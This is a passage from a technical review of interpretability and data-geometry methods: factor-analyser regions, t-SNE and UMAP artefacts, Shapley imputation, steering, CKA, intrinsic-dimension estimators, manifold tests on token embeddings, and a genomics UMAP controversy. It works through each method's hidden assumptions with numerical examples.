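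Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a more flexible model, a mixture of factor analysers. An activation in region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_kz + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre and the columns of $W_k$ are directions of variation within it. This combines the cluster assumption with a local, flat version of the manifold assumption. It needs less from the shared-factor assumption than an SAE does, because each region has its own directions. The user still chooses the number of regions, between about 1,000 and 32,000 in their experiments, and they gave every region ten directions. A long curve would come out as a chain of neighbouring regions.

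The individual directions have no fixed meaning. The strengths $z$ follow a normal distribution that is unchanged by rotation, so rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves leaves the predicted data unchanged. The model can identify the ten-dimensional subspace but not a preferred set of axes in it. Giving a single axis a meaning therefore requires an assumption beyond the model, such as sparsity.

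t-SNE and UMAP turn activations into two-dimensional plots. For each point $i$, t-SNE gives every other point $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

and then arranges the points on the page so that their weights there are similar. It sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This removes most differences in density, and a tight group and a loose one can look equally large. UMAP builds a similar network of neighbours, and its derivation assumes that the points are spread evenly over a manifold once distance is rescaled around each one.

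Both methods can be run on any data and are designed mainly to keep neighbouring points together. Treating clusters on the plot as real groups, or the gaps between them as distances, also assumes that two dimensions can represent the true arrangement. Ten groups can all be equally far apart in activation space, which is impossible for more than three points on a flat page. Proofs that t-SNE separates groups assume that the data already contain well-separated groups.

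### Removing features from the input

Attribution methods divide a network's output among the features of its input, such as words or pixels. Many do this by removing features and recording how the output changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change over every order in which the features could be revealed. With two features the value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac12\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right],$$

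where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known.

A network needs a value for every feature, so $v$ is undefined until the user decides what to put in place of the missing ones. Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network outputs the first. Both are 1 in the input to be explained. If the user draws the missing feature from the whole dataset, ignoring the known one, $v(\{2\})$ is 0.5, and the first feature gets a value of 0.5 and the second gets 0. If the user draws only values that occur together with the known feature, $v(\{2\})$ is 1, and each feature gets 0.25.

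The two options agree if the features are independent. Otherwise, the first describes how the network's formula responds, but it tests inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. If images lie near a low-dimensional surface, replacing pixels independently almost always moves them away from that surface. The second option avoids such inputs, but it credits a feature that the network never uses and requires a good model of the data.

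### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures the change in the output. The measured effect is real whatever the geometry of the activations. But researchers often copy only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, as Engels and colleagues did when they changed a weekday's position on its circle. The patched activation then combines one text's values inside the subspace with other values outside it. Concluding that the subspace carries the concept when the network runs normally requires assuming that the two parts can vary independently, so that the network could have produced a similar combination itself.

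Steering with a fixed vector assumes that adding the vector has the same effect on meaning from any starting activation. This is true if concepts are straight directions, but not if they lie on a curve. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday's activation to Tuesday's. Adding it again gives a point 58% further from the centre than any of the days, instead of Wednesday's activation.

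Shafran and colleagues use two kinds of steering that differ in this respect. One moves the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$x \to (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k.$$

This moves the activation toward a specific point, so it does not need to assume that a step has the same effect everywhere. But it shrinks everything else in the activation, and at $\alpha = 1$ nothing specific to the text is left. The other method adds a combination of the region's directions, which keeps the rest of the activation but assumes that the activation starts where those directions apply.

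### Scores that compare models

A similarity score compares the activations that two models compute for the same inputs. Since the models have different coordinates, the score must ignore some differences, and the choice of what to ignore is an assumption. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two sets of similarities. Its linear version ignores rotations and overall scale, but assumes that the relative scale of activations along different directions is meaningful.

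Suppose both models store the same two uncorrelated factors in perpendicular directions, with variances $p_1$ and $p_2$ in one model and $q_1$ and $q_2$ in the other. Linear CKA is then

$$\frac{p_1q_1 + p_2q_2}{\sqrt{p_1^2+p_2^2}\,\sqrt{q_1^2+q_2^2}}.$$

If two models encode the same two factors, with variances of 1 and 1 in the first model and 1 and 0.01 in the second, their CKA score is only 0.71. Canonical correlation analysis gives them a perfect score because it ignores how much each factor is stretched. Conversely, if both models have variances of 1 and 0.01 but share only the larger factor, CKA is almost exactly 1. A high CKA score shows that the models arrange these inputs similarly by the chosen measure. To conclude that they have learned the same factors, one must also assume that a factor's importance depends on its variance.

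The table lists these assumptions. If an assumption is marked "to run", the computation is undefined without it or a similar one. If it is marked "meaning", the output estimates something else when the assumption is false. If it is marked "reading", only the usual conclusion depends on it.

| Method | Assumption | Needed for | What the output means if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The concept is linearly readable, and its direction is perpendicular to the others | Reading | How well a weighted sum predicts the label |
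| Difference of means | The groups differ in one feature only | Reading | The average of all the differences between the groups |
| PCA | Factors are uncorrelated, perpendicular and unequal in variance | Reading | Directions of greatest variance, which may mix factors |
| SAE | Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and concepts have shapes that suit the encoder | Meaning | A dictionary for compressing activations |
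| Clustering | Activations form groups of the shape that the algorithm expects | Meaning | A division of a continuous cloud into pieces |
| t-SNE and UMAP | Two dimensions can show how the groups are arranged | Meaning | A rough guide to which points are neighbours |
| Shapley values | A rule for filling in missing features, often that they are independent | To run | The response to inputs that may never occur |
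| Activation patching | The copied part varies independently of the rest | Reading | The effect of an unnatural combination |
| Steering with a fixed vector | A step has the same meaning from every starting point | Reading | The effect of one push from one place |
| Similarity scores | The score ignores only differences that don't matter | Reading | Agreement on the chosen inputs by the chosen measure |

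### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools do not use dictionaries. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing networks completely and now concentrates on research that could help safety work within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey favours tools that translate activations into text, and some of the company's monitors are already based on them.

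*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model writes a description of an activation and a second produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The method uses no list of directions, sparsity penalty or flat boundary around each concept. The second model ends with a linear map plus a constant, but its earlier layers are nonlinear, so its outputs can follow a curve or fall into separate groups.

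The method still assumes that activations are compressible, since a few paragraphs have to hold most of what matters in thousands of numbers. The second model recovered 60% to 80% of the variance from the descriptions. Squared distance also makes variance the measure of importance, as in PCA. If a direction accounts for a thousandth of the variance, leaving it out of the description lowers the score by at most a thousandth, even if that direction determines the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rescale every activation to length one, which discards any information in its length.

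Their steering experiments again assume a flat geometry. They took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation halfway through a rhyming couplet, changed its references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation. This assumes that the difference between two rebuilt activations means the same thing when added to the real one. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

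Taking the descriptions literally requires the non-geometric assumption that they are true. Nothing in the training objective rewards true or even readable descriptions. Readability comes from first training both models on ordinary summaries and from penalizing the writer for drifting too far. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, though the general theme is usually right.

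The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, produces single words and relies more heavily on linearity. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a network changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, which assumes that the network responds to a given direction roughly the same way everywhere. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens by sorting activations into clusters, computing an average for each cluster and giving little weight to clusters that produce poor results. The clusters mainly remove noise, and the finished lens still applies the same linear map to every activation in a layer.

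## Whether intrinsic dimension can be measured and the manifold assumption tested

Estimators of intrinsic dimension return a number for any set of points, whether or not the points lie near a surface, a weakness they share with many interpretability methods. The estimates of 7 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues reported for image collections are therefore only as reliable as the estimator used.

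### Dimension from distances to neighbours

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) derives this estimator from how volume grows with radius. Suppose points cover a $d$-dimensional surface evenly, and a given point's $k$-th nearest neighbour is at distance $r_k$. Each of the $k-1$ closer neighbours then lies within distance $r$ of the point with probability $(r/r_k)^d$. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the average of $\log(r_k/r_j)$ over these closer neighbours has an expected value of $1/d$, so the estimator takes the reciprocal of this average.

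For example, if a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2, then

$$\frac{1}{m} = \frac{\log(2/1) + \log(2/1.5)}{2} = \frac{0.693 + 0.288}{2} = 0.490,$$

and the estimated dimension $m$ is about 2.04.

An estimate from one point is very noisy. It is also too high on average, because it is the reciprocal of a noisy average, and such a reciprocal tends to exceed the reciprocal of the average's expected value. With three neighbours, the expected estimate is twice the true dimension. Levina and Bickel's correction, which divides by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$, would lower the estimate in the example from 2.04 to 1.02. Pope and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the reciprocals of the single-point estimates and then inverting the result.

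Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate the dimension $d$ using only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The probability that the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points in two dimensions, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. The method sorts all the points' ratios and finds the $d$ that best fits their distribution. The ratio of 1.5 in the example above would give an estimate of $1/\log 1.5$, or about 2.47.

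Because the method uses only two neighbours, the points have to be evenly spread only as far as the second one. It estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, which is two-dimensional. However, it is sensitive to outliers. For a 20-dimensional dataset with some very distant points, the estimate was 6.05, and it rose to 22.16 after the researchers discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance. They adopted this step as standard.

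### Why high dimensions look lower

Both methods assume that a point's nearest neighbours are close to it, which is rarely true in high dimensions. Suppose 5,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly. The nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically about 0.014 away in two dimensions, but about 0.84 away in 50. In 50 dimensions, 99.5% of the points also lie in the outer tenth of the radius, so neighbourhoods that large around nearly all of them extend outside the ball, where there are no points. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than $r^{50}$, and the estimate is too low.

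More data would help, but keeping the nearest neighbour within 0.1 of the centre would take about $10^{50}$ points. Levina and Bickel thought the shortage of close neighbours was a bigger problem than the edges, because removing points near the edge barely improved their estimates.

Schulte and Rügamer measured the bias by drawing 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension. Both estimators gave values that were too low, and the error grew rapidly with the true dimension. Changing the number of recorded coordinates made little difference. Researchers often respond by calling their estimates lower bounds, but a lower bound cannot support the manifold assumption, which is that the dimension is low. Pope and colleagues checked their estimator on generated images of dogs and found that it works at around ten dimensions, which gives some reassurance about the estimates for handwritten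 digits but not for ImageNet.

Levina and Bickel expected the bias to matter little in practice, because reducing the dimension of data has little benefit when its intrinsic dimension is high. This argument is not evidence that the intrinsic dimension is low, though it is a reason to hope so.

### Calibrating on shapes of known dimension

One remedy is to compare the data with artificial points of known dimension. DANCo simulates the same number of points in balls of every candidate dimension, then chooses the dimension whose distances and angles between neighbours best match those in the data. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, compared ten estimators on 24 artificial shapes. DANCo had an average error of 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for the two-neighbour method and 18.8% for Levina and Bickel's.

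Levina and Bickel had warned that calibration would not solve the problem, because the bias also depends on how the points are distributed. Huang and colleagues' results support the warning. They generated points with 70 dimensions and multiplied each point by a random amount, so that some lay much further from the centre than others. DANCo's estimate was 22.8 for these points and 71.9 after the random scaling was removed. They traced DANCo's error to the average angle between neighbours, and a version that ignores this average gave 66.7 on the scaled points.

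Photographs are similarly uneven because some have much more contrast than others. For ImageNet's photographs of koalas, DANCo gave 24.9 dimensions and the modified version 45.0. After the researchers adjusted every photograph to the same average brightness and contrast, the two versions gave 72.2 and 70.0. This adjustment removes two ways the photographs can differ and cannot add any (provided none of them is almost blank). It therefore cannot have raised the true dimension, so at least some of these estimates must be far from correct.

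Estimates for handwritten digits also disagree. Huang and colleagues cite estimates of 66 to 152 dimensions per digit from a method based on diffusion models, while Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for the whole collection. All these estimates are small compared with the number of pixels in an ImageNet photograph, but 152 is not a dramatic reduction from the 784 pixels in a digit image.

### Dimension depends on the scale

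Some of the disagreement arises because a dataset can have different dimensions at different scales. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional at the scale of centimetres and three-dimensional at the scale of microns. Levina and Bickel found that 100 points scattered closely around a line gave an estimate near 1, while 2,000 points filled the space around the line and gave a higher estimate. Collecting more data brings neighbours closer together, so the estimate describes a finer scale.

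Facco and colleagues argue that the dimension at the finest scale is often useless. A molecule of $N$ atoms can in principle move in $3N$ directions, but most of these movements are tiny because neighbouring atoms get in the way. To count only the "soft" directions, in which the data vary substantially, they repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller random samples and look for a range of sample sizes over which it stays constant. They tried this on 50,000 points from a plane, with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate held steady at two for samples of about 1,000 points and rose for larger ones, as the noise became visible.

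Without such a plateau, an estimate has no clear meaning. It can also be wrong even when the true factors are simple. Levina and Bickel applied their method to the computer-rendered faces that Tenenbaum and colleagues had used, which vary in three ways, and got 4.3. For a video of a hand rotating along a single path, they got 3.1. They considered both results reasonable because it takes several basic images to represent the different poses. This confuses intrinsic dimension with the number of basic images needed to represent the data. The images of the rotating hand lie on a one-dimensional curve, even if that curve spans many linear dimensions.

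### Estimates that rise inside a network

Researchers have used these estimators on neural networks for years and have consistently found that the estimated dimension of the activations rises over the early layers and falls towards the output. Some interpret the rise as the formation of abstract concepts, but Schulte and Rügamer argue that the intrinsic dimension cannot actually be rising.

Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which describes how quickly the probability $\mu$ inside a small ball $B(x,\rho)$ around a point $x$ shrinks with the ball's radius:

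$$d(x) = \lim_{\rho \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho}.$$

If halving a small radius $\rho$ divides the probability within $\rho$ of a point $x$ by four, the dimension at $x$ is two. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor $L$. Everything within $\rho$ of $x$ then lands within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ contains at least as much probability as the original ball. If the original probability shrinks like $\rho^2$, the probability within $r = L\rho$ of $f(x)$ cannot shrink faster than $(r/L)^2$. The constant $L$ changes the amount of probability but not the exponent, so the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most two.

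The standard parts of a network, including weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, are Lipschitz. Self-attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. This condition is mild because pixel values and word embeddings are bounded. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so no layer can raise the dimension of its input.

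Schulte and Rügamer then checked whether the estimates do rise. They tested convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-34 on 500 photographs from each of seven ImageNet categories, three vision transformers on 5,000 photographs, and three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. For the language models, they took the activation at the last position of each passage and averaged six estimates, each comparing a pair of neighbours, from the first and second up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three language models.

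The estimated dimension rose in the early layers of the language models because the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards one. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.5, adding 3 to both distances raises the two-neighbour estimate from 2.5 to 8.5.

Schulte and Rügamer consider the growing length of activations from layer to layer a likely cause of the rise. Layer width is constant in these language models, so it cannot explain the rise, and the angles between activations hardly changed. But growth in length cannot be the whole explanation, because making every activation longer by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged, and in the convolutional networks the activations mostly got shorter.

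A better match was the entropy of the variance. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal component, this entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

It is zero when all the variance is in one direction and highest when the variance is spread evenly over many. It rose and fell much as the estimated dimension did in all three kinds of network. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates probably reflect how variance is spread across directions, and that they are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension.

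### What the theorem rules out

The theorem describes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, but the estimators always use a radius above zero. If 200 points are scattered over a strip one unit long and a thousandth of a unit wide, neighbours are about 0.005 apart, so the strip looks like a line and the estimate will be close to one. A layer that stretches the width by a factor of 1,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about two. The exact dimension is two both before and after, as the theorem requires, but the higher estimate reflects a real change, because a negligible direction has become an important one. The entropy also rises, from almost zero to $\log 2$, which may be why the two measures move together.

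The theorem shows that published curves do not track the exact dimension, but they could still be tracking the number of soft directions. Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimate should never rise from layer to layer. That is a fair requirement for estimates of the exact dimension, but it would rule out an estimator that correctly counted soft directions in the strip. Entropy is not a substitute for dimension either. The joint code in Shai and colleagues' experiment would have spread its variance over more than a hundred directions while having an intrinsic dimension of ten.

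For transformers, the theorem allows even the exact dimension of the activations that Schulte and Rügamer measured to rise. The theorem limits the dimension of the whole sequence of activations, while their curves describe a single position, which can gather information from others. Each layer computes the activation at the last position, for example, from the activations at every earlier position as well as its own. The clearest case is the vision transformers, where Schulte and Rügamer measured a special position that starts with the same vector for every image. Its dimension is zero at the input and has to rise if the position is to carry any continuously varying information about the image.

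Text raises a further difficulty, which Schulte and Rügamer point out themselves. There are only countably many possible prompts, so the activations at any layer are isolated points or, at most, a countable set of them. The exact dimension of such a set is zero. For language models, the exact dimension is therefore zero at every layer, and an estimator that tracked it would never report anything else. Only dimension at a chosen scale can tell researchers anything about these models. (Digital images are also finite in number, but Schulte and Rügamer treat them as samples of a continuous world.)

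The contradiction therefore holds for convolutional networks, where researchers measured entire layers, and better estimators have not removed it. Huang and colleagues ran their modified method on four convolutional networks with 500 images at a time, and the estimates rose and then fell, as they did with the two older methods. At the peak, their method gave between 115 and 248 dimensions, depending on the network. Putting the average angle back into the calculation reduced this to between 17 and 37. The shape of the curve seems robust, but its height depends heavily on the method. All three methods use ratios of neighbour distances, so their agreement on the shape is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

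### A test with a guarantee

Even an accurate low estimate of intrinsic dimension would not establish the manifold assumption, because the estimators presuppose a surface. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, give a direct test of the assumption, in which the user chooses a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$, a minimum reach $\tau$ (which limits how sharply the surface can bend) and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the average squared distance from the data to the surface. These choices make the approximate version of the assumption precise.

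The test answers "yes" or "no". "Yes" means that some surface has a volume of at most $CV$, a reach of at least $\tau/C$ and an average squared distance of at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on $d$. "No" means that no surface has a volume of at most $V/C$, a reach of at least $C\tau$ and an average squared distance of at most $\varepsilon/C$. The answer is correct with whatever probability the user asks for.

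If $C$ were 10, "yes" would allow a surface ten times larger than the user specified, and "no" would rule out only surfaces ten times smaller. For data between these two cases, both answers are true, and neither settles whether the surface the user specified exists.

The main achievement is that the amount of data needed does not depend on the ambient dimension. It is of the order of

$$n = \frac{N\ln^4(N/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right),$$

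where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of a wrong answer. But the amount is enormous. Take a two-dimensional surface of area 1, a reach of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, for data inside a ball of radius 1. Setting the unknown constants to one, $N$ is 1,100 and $n$ is about 200 billion.

The computation is worse still. The number of arithmetic steps is of the order of

$$\exp\left(C\,\frac{V}{\tau^d}\,n\ln\frac{1}{\tau}\right),$$

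which in this example is a number with about 20 trillion digits. These are worst-case guarantees, and a cleverer algorithm might need far less, but nobody could run this one on a collection of photographs. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, add that Fefferman and colleagues never give the values of key constants, without which a user could not interpret the answer anyway.

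Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, offer a version of the test that can be run in practice. It sorts the data by estimated local dimension, fits surfaces to the resulting parts and tests whether the points lie further from the surfaces than expected. It has no comparable guarantee, and they demonstrated it on only two datasets, a sphere with a line and a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge. Both are three-dimensional and densely sampled, whereas machine learning data is high-dimensional and sparsely sampled.

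### Counting the tokens around a token

Robinson and colleagues designed a practical test of the manifold assumption and applied it to language models' input embeddings. These are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for the tokens in its input, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the test counts how many other tokens' vectors lie within a radius $r$ of its own as $r$ grows. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the count grows like $r^d$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. If the slope changes significantly, the test rejects the hypothesis that the embeddings form a manifold near that token.

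A narrow strip is a manifold, but the slope of its plot falls from two to one once the radius exceeds the strip's width. Noise around a surface also makes the slope fall, because it adds directions that matter only at small radii. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a broader hypothesis, that the embeddings form a "fibre bundle", which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but never to rise. They look for a rise at smaller and larger radii separately.

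They set the significance threshold at 0.001, so a regular token would have a one in a thousand chance of failing. The last column of the table gives the number of failures expected at that threshold if every token were regular, with no correction for the number of tests.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections (smaller radii) | Fibre-bundle rejections (larger radii) | Manifold rejections expected by chance |
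|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing, but the counts of manifold rejections are close to what an uncorrected test would produce by chance. The smallest p-values in each model are more convincing, since one genuine failure is enough to refute the claim that all the embeddings lie on a manifold of the specified kind. They range from about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ in Llemma to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in Mistral, and at least one token in each model would remain significant at the 1% level after a strict correction for the number of tokens.

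The slope rule applies only at radii smaller than the surface's reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated from plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a smooth but sharply bending surface could fail the test. A rejection therefore means that the embeddings near a token have either a singularity, such as a cusp or a pinch point, or high curvature, and the test does not distinguish between them. Uneven token density could also change the slope, because the rule is exact only as the radius shrinks to zero and density can vary across a ball of finite size.

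Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregular tokens may be ones with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor". If so, the same tokens should tend to fail the test in models that share a vocabulary. Llemma and Mistral share one, but the tokens that fail are very different in the two models. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, but false positives would also differ between the models.

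They also have an argument that does not depend on these rejections. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but their estimates of local dimension vary widely. In Mistral, the estimates for the middle half of the tokens range from 9 to 220 at smaller radii. This counts against a single manifold if the estimates are roughly right. But such estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, and in Llemma at least half of them are exactly 4,096, the full width of the embeddings, which is hard to believe with only 32,016 tokens.

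The results are stronger evidence against the exact version of the manifold assumption than against the approximate one, because embeddings with a few irregular points would still be compressible. The other 99.9% of tokens passed the test, but that doesn't support the assumption, because the test may have had too little data to detect a problem.

### From embeddings to later layers and outputs

The embeddings are a finite list of vectors, one per token, and they are the same in every text. In later layers, a token's activation also depends on its context. "Monitor" has a different activation in a sentence about screens than in one about supervision, so a single irregular point in the list can become many well-separated activations. Most claims about manifolds in language models, such as those about days and months, concern these later activations, which Robinson and colleagues did not test.

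They argue mathematically that context cannot be relied on to remove the irregularities. They treat a prompt of $w$ tokens as a list of $w$ separate embeddings, and argue that if lists of one length form a manifold, lists one token longer cannot. The proof relies on the claim that if the product of two spaces is a manifold, and one of the spaces is a manifold, then the other must be too, which is false in general. In 1959 R. H. Bing described a space that is not a manifold although its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such examples are unusual, so the argument may hold for realistic embeddings, but it needs a further assumption.

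A second theorem gives conditions under which irregularities reach the output. If the embeddings lie inside a $d$-dimensional manifold in a space of $\ell$ dimensions, and someone collects $m$ tokens of output from a prompt of $w$ tokens, the conditions are

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w.$$

An output of 97 tokens is enough for Mistral, which has $d = 48$ and both $w$ and $\ell$ equal to 4,096. Pythia also meets the conditions, while GPT-2 and Llemma meet them only with the much lower dimensions estimated at larger radii. The theorem covers "generic" transformers, meaning almost all possible settings of the weights. Training does not choose weights at random, so a trained model could be an exception.

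From this, Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but they leave the experiments to future work. The prediction does not follow from a singularity alone. A transformer's output probabilities change continuously with its input vectors, whatever shape those vectors form, so two tokens with nearly identical embeddings will produce nearly identical probabilities even at a cusp. The weights determine how sensitive the model is near a token. A direct test would replace irregular tokens in many prompts with regular ones of similar meaning and frequency, and compare how much the responses vary.

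## Whether the groups are in the data or made by the method

t-SNE and UMAP also work from distances between neighbours, and they produce many of the plots in which researchers look for groups. Such plots are much easier to make than the comparison of image generators that Brown and colleagues used to look for gaps between classes. They are also easy to misread, because both methods can draw sharp groups when the groups in the data are faint or absent.

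### From distances to a plot

t-SNE begins by dividing each point's neighbour weights by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. Point $i$ picks point $j$ as its neighbour with probability

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the distance scale for point $i$. t-SNE then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points, which gives each pair a single weight $P_{ij}$.

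On the page, a pair at positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ has a weight $Q_{ij}$ proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$. t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce

$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}},$$

which is zero when the two sets of weights match.

The page formula falls off more slowly with distance than the data formula, which widens gaps. Suppose $\sigma_i = 1$ and a point has a neighbour at distance 1, both in the data and on the page. Another point at distance 3.2 in the data has about a hundredth of that neighbour's weight. To have a hundredth of the neighbour's weight on the page, it must be at distance 14.

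But t-SNE can lose the strength of the grouping earlier, when it divides by the sum to get probabilities. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose two groups have points that are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups. Each point then gets an extra coordinate of its own, where it has the value 7 and every other point has zero. Any two points differ by 7 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 98 to their squared distance. The distances become 9.95 within groups and 10.34 between them. The points are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE produces the same plots as before.

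### Different data, same plot

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds its main theorems on this cancellation. It measures separation with the silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. In the example, the extra coordinates reduce the score from 0.67 to 0.04. The paper proves that any grouped dataset has "impostors", datasets with scores arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. It also constructs an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The impostor's t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's, and UMAP plots were misleading in much the same way.

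An impostor keeps the original groups and the order of each point's neighbours. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly the same effect as the extra coordinates, so ignoring the constant can help t-SNE find groups that noise has obscured, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem shows that a plot can make weak groups look stronger than they are, not that it can show groups that are absent from the data.

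A method is more likely to show groups that aren't in the data when all the distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally spaced points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes led to strikingly different t-SNE plots. They prove that arbitrarily small changes can produce any plot t-SNE can make. However, they chose the changes deliberately, and accidental differences are less likely to form such neat patterns.

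t-SNE can also hide real groups. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly. They then added one point at the mean of the data, and the two groups disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the mean, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took much of their weight. With 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by a language model's activations, 220 added points halved the plot's silhouette score for the five topics.

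Small, distant groups can also disappear because t-SNE makes each point's neighbour probabilities add up to one, however far away the neighbours are, and so always draws the point fairly close to other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

### A plot of American genomes

All of Us is a US research programme that aims to enrol at least a million people. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) described the programme's first 245,388 genomes and included UMAP plots coloured by participants' self-described race and ethnicity. The colours seemed to form distinct groups. In *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024), the geneticist Ewan Birney warned that many people would take such figures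 as evidence that race and ethnicity align closely with genetics. Bick conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis.

In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 230,016 of the participants with PCA and other standard methods of population genetics, and found gradients instead of discrete clusters. For instance, "Hispanic or Latino" participants filled nearly the whole triangle between African, European and Native American ancestry. They also report that 93.4% of genetic variation lies within race and ethnicity groups, but this does not rule out clusters by itself, since small differences at many places in the genome can add up to a clear separation. The many participants with intermediate ancestry are better evidence against discrete clusters.

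Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, reproduced the effect with public data on African Americans, Puerto Ricans and three European and West African populations. UMAP put the two American populations in distinct clusters, though each cluster included some members of the other population. PCA placed the same people along a continuous range between the Europeans and the West Africans.

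### When the plots are right

Defenders of these methods claim only that the plots keep neighbours together and separate groups that exist. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that t-SNE gives each group a separate cluster in the plot if the groups are roughly round and far enough apart. These proofs do not show that every cluster in the plot corresponds to a group in the data. Even some real datasets with clear groups fail the proofs' conditions, and Yang and colleagues (2021) found examples that t-SNE also displays badly.

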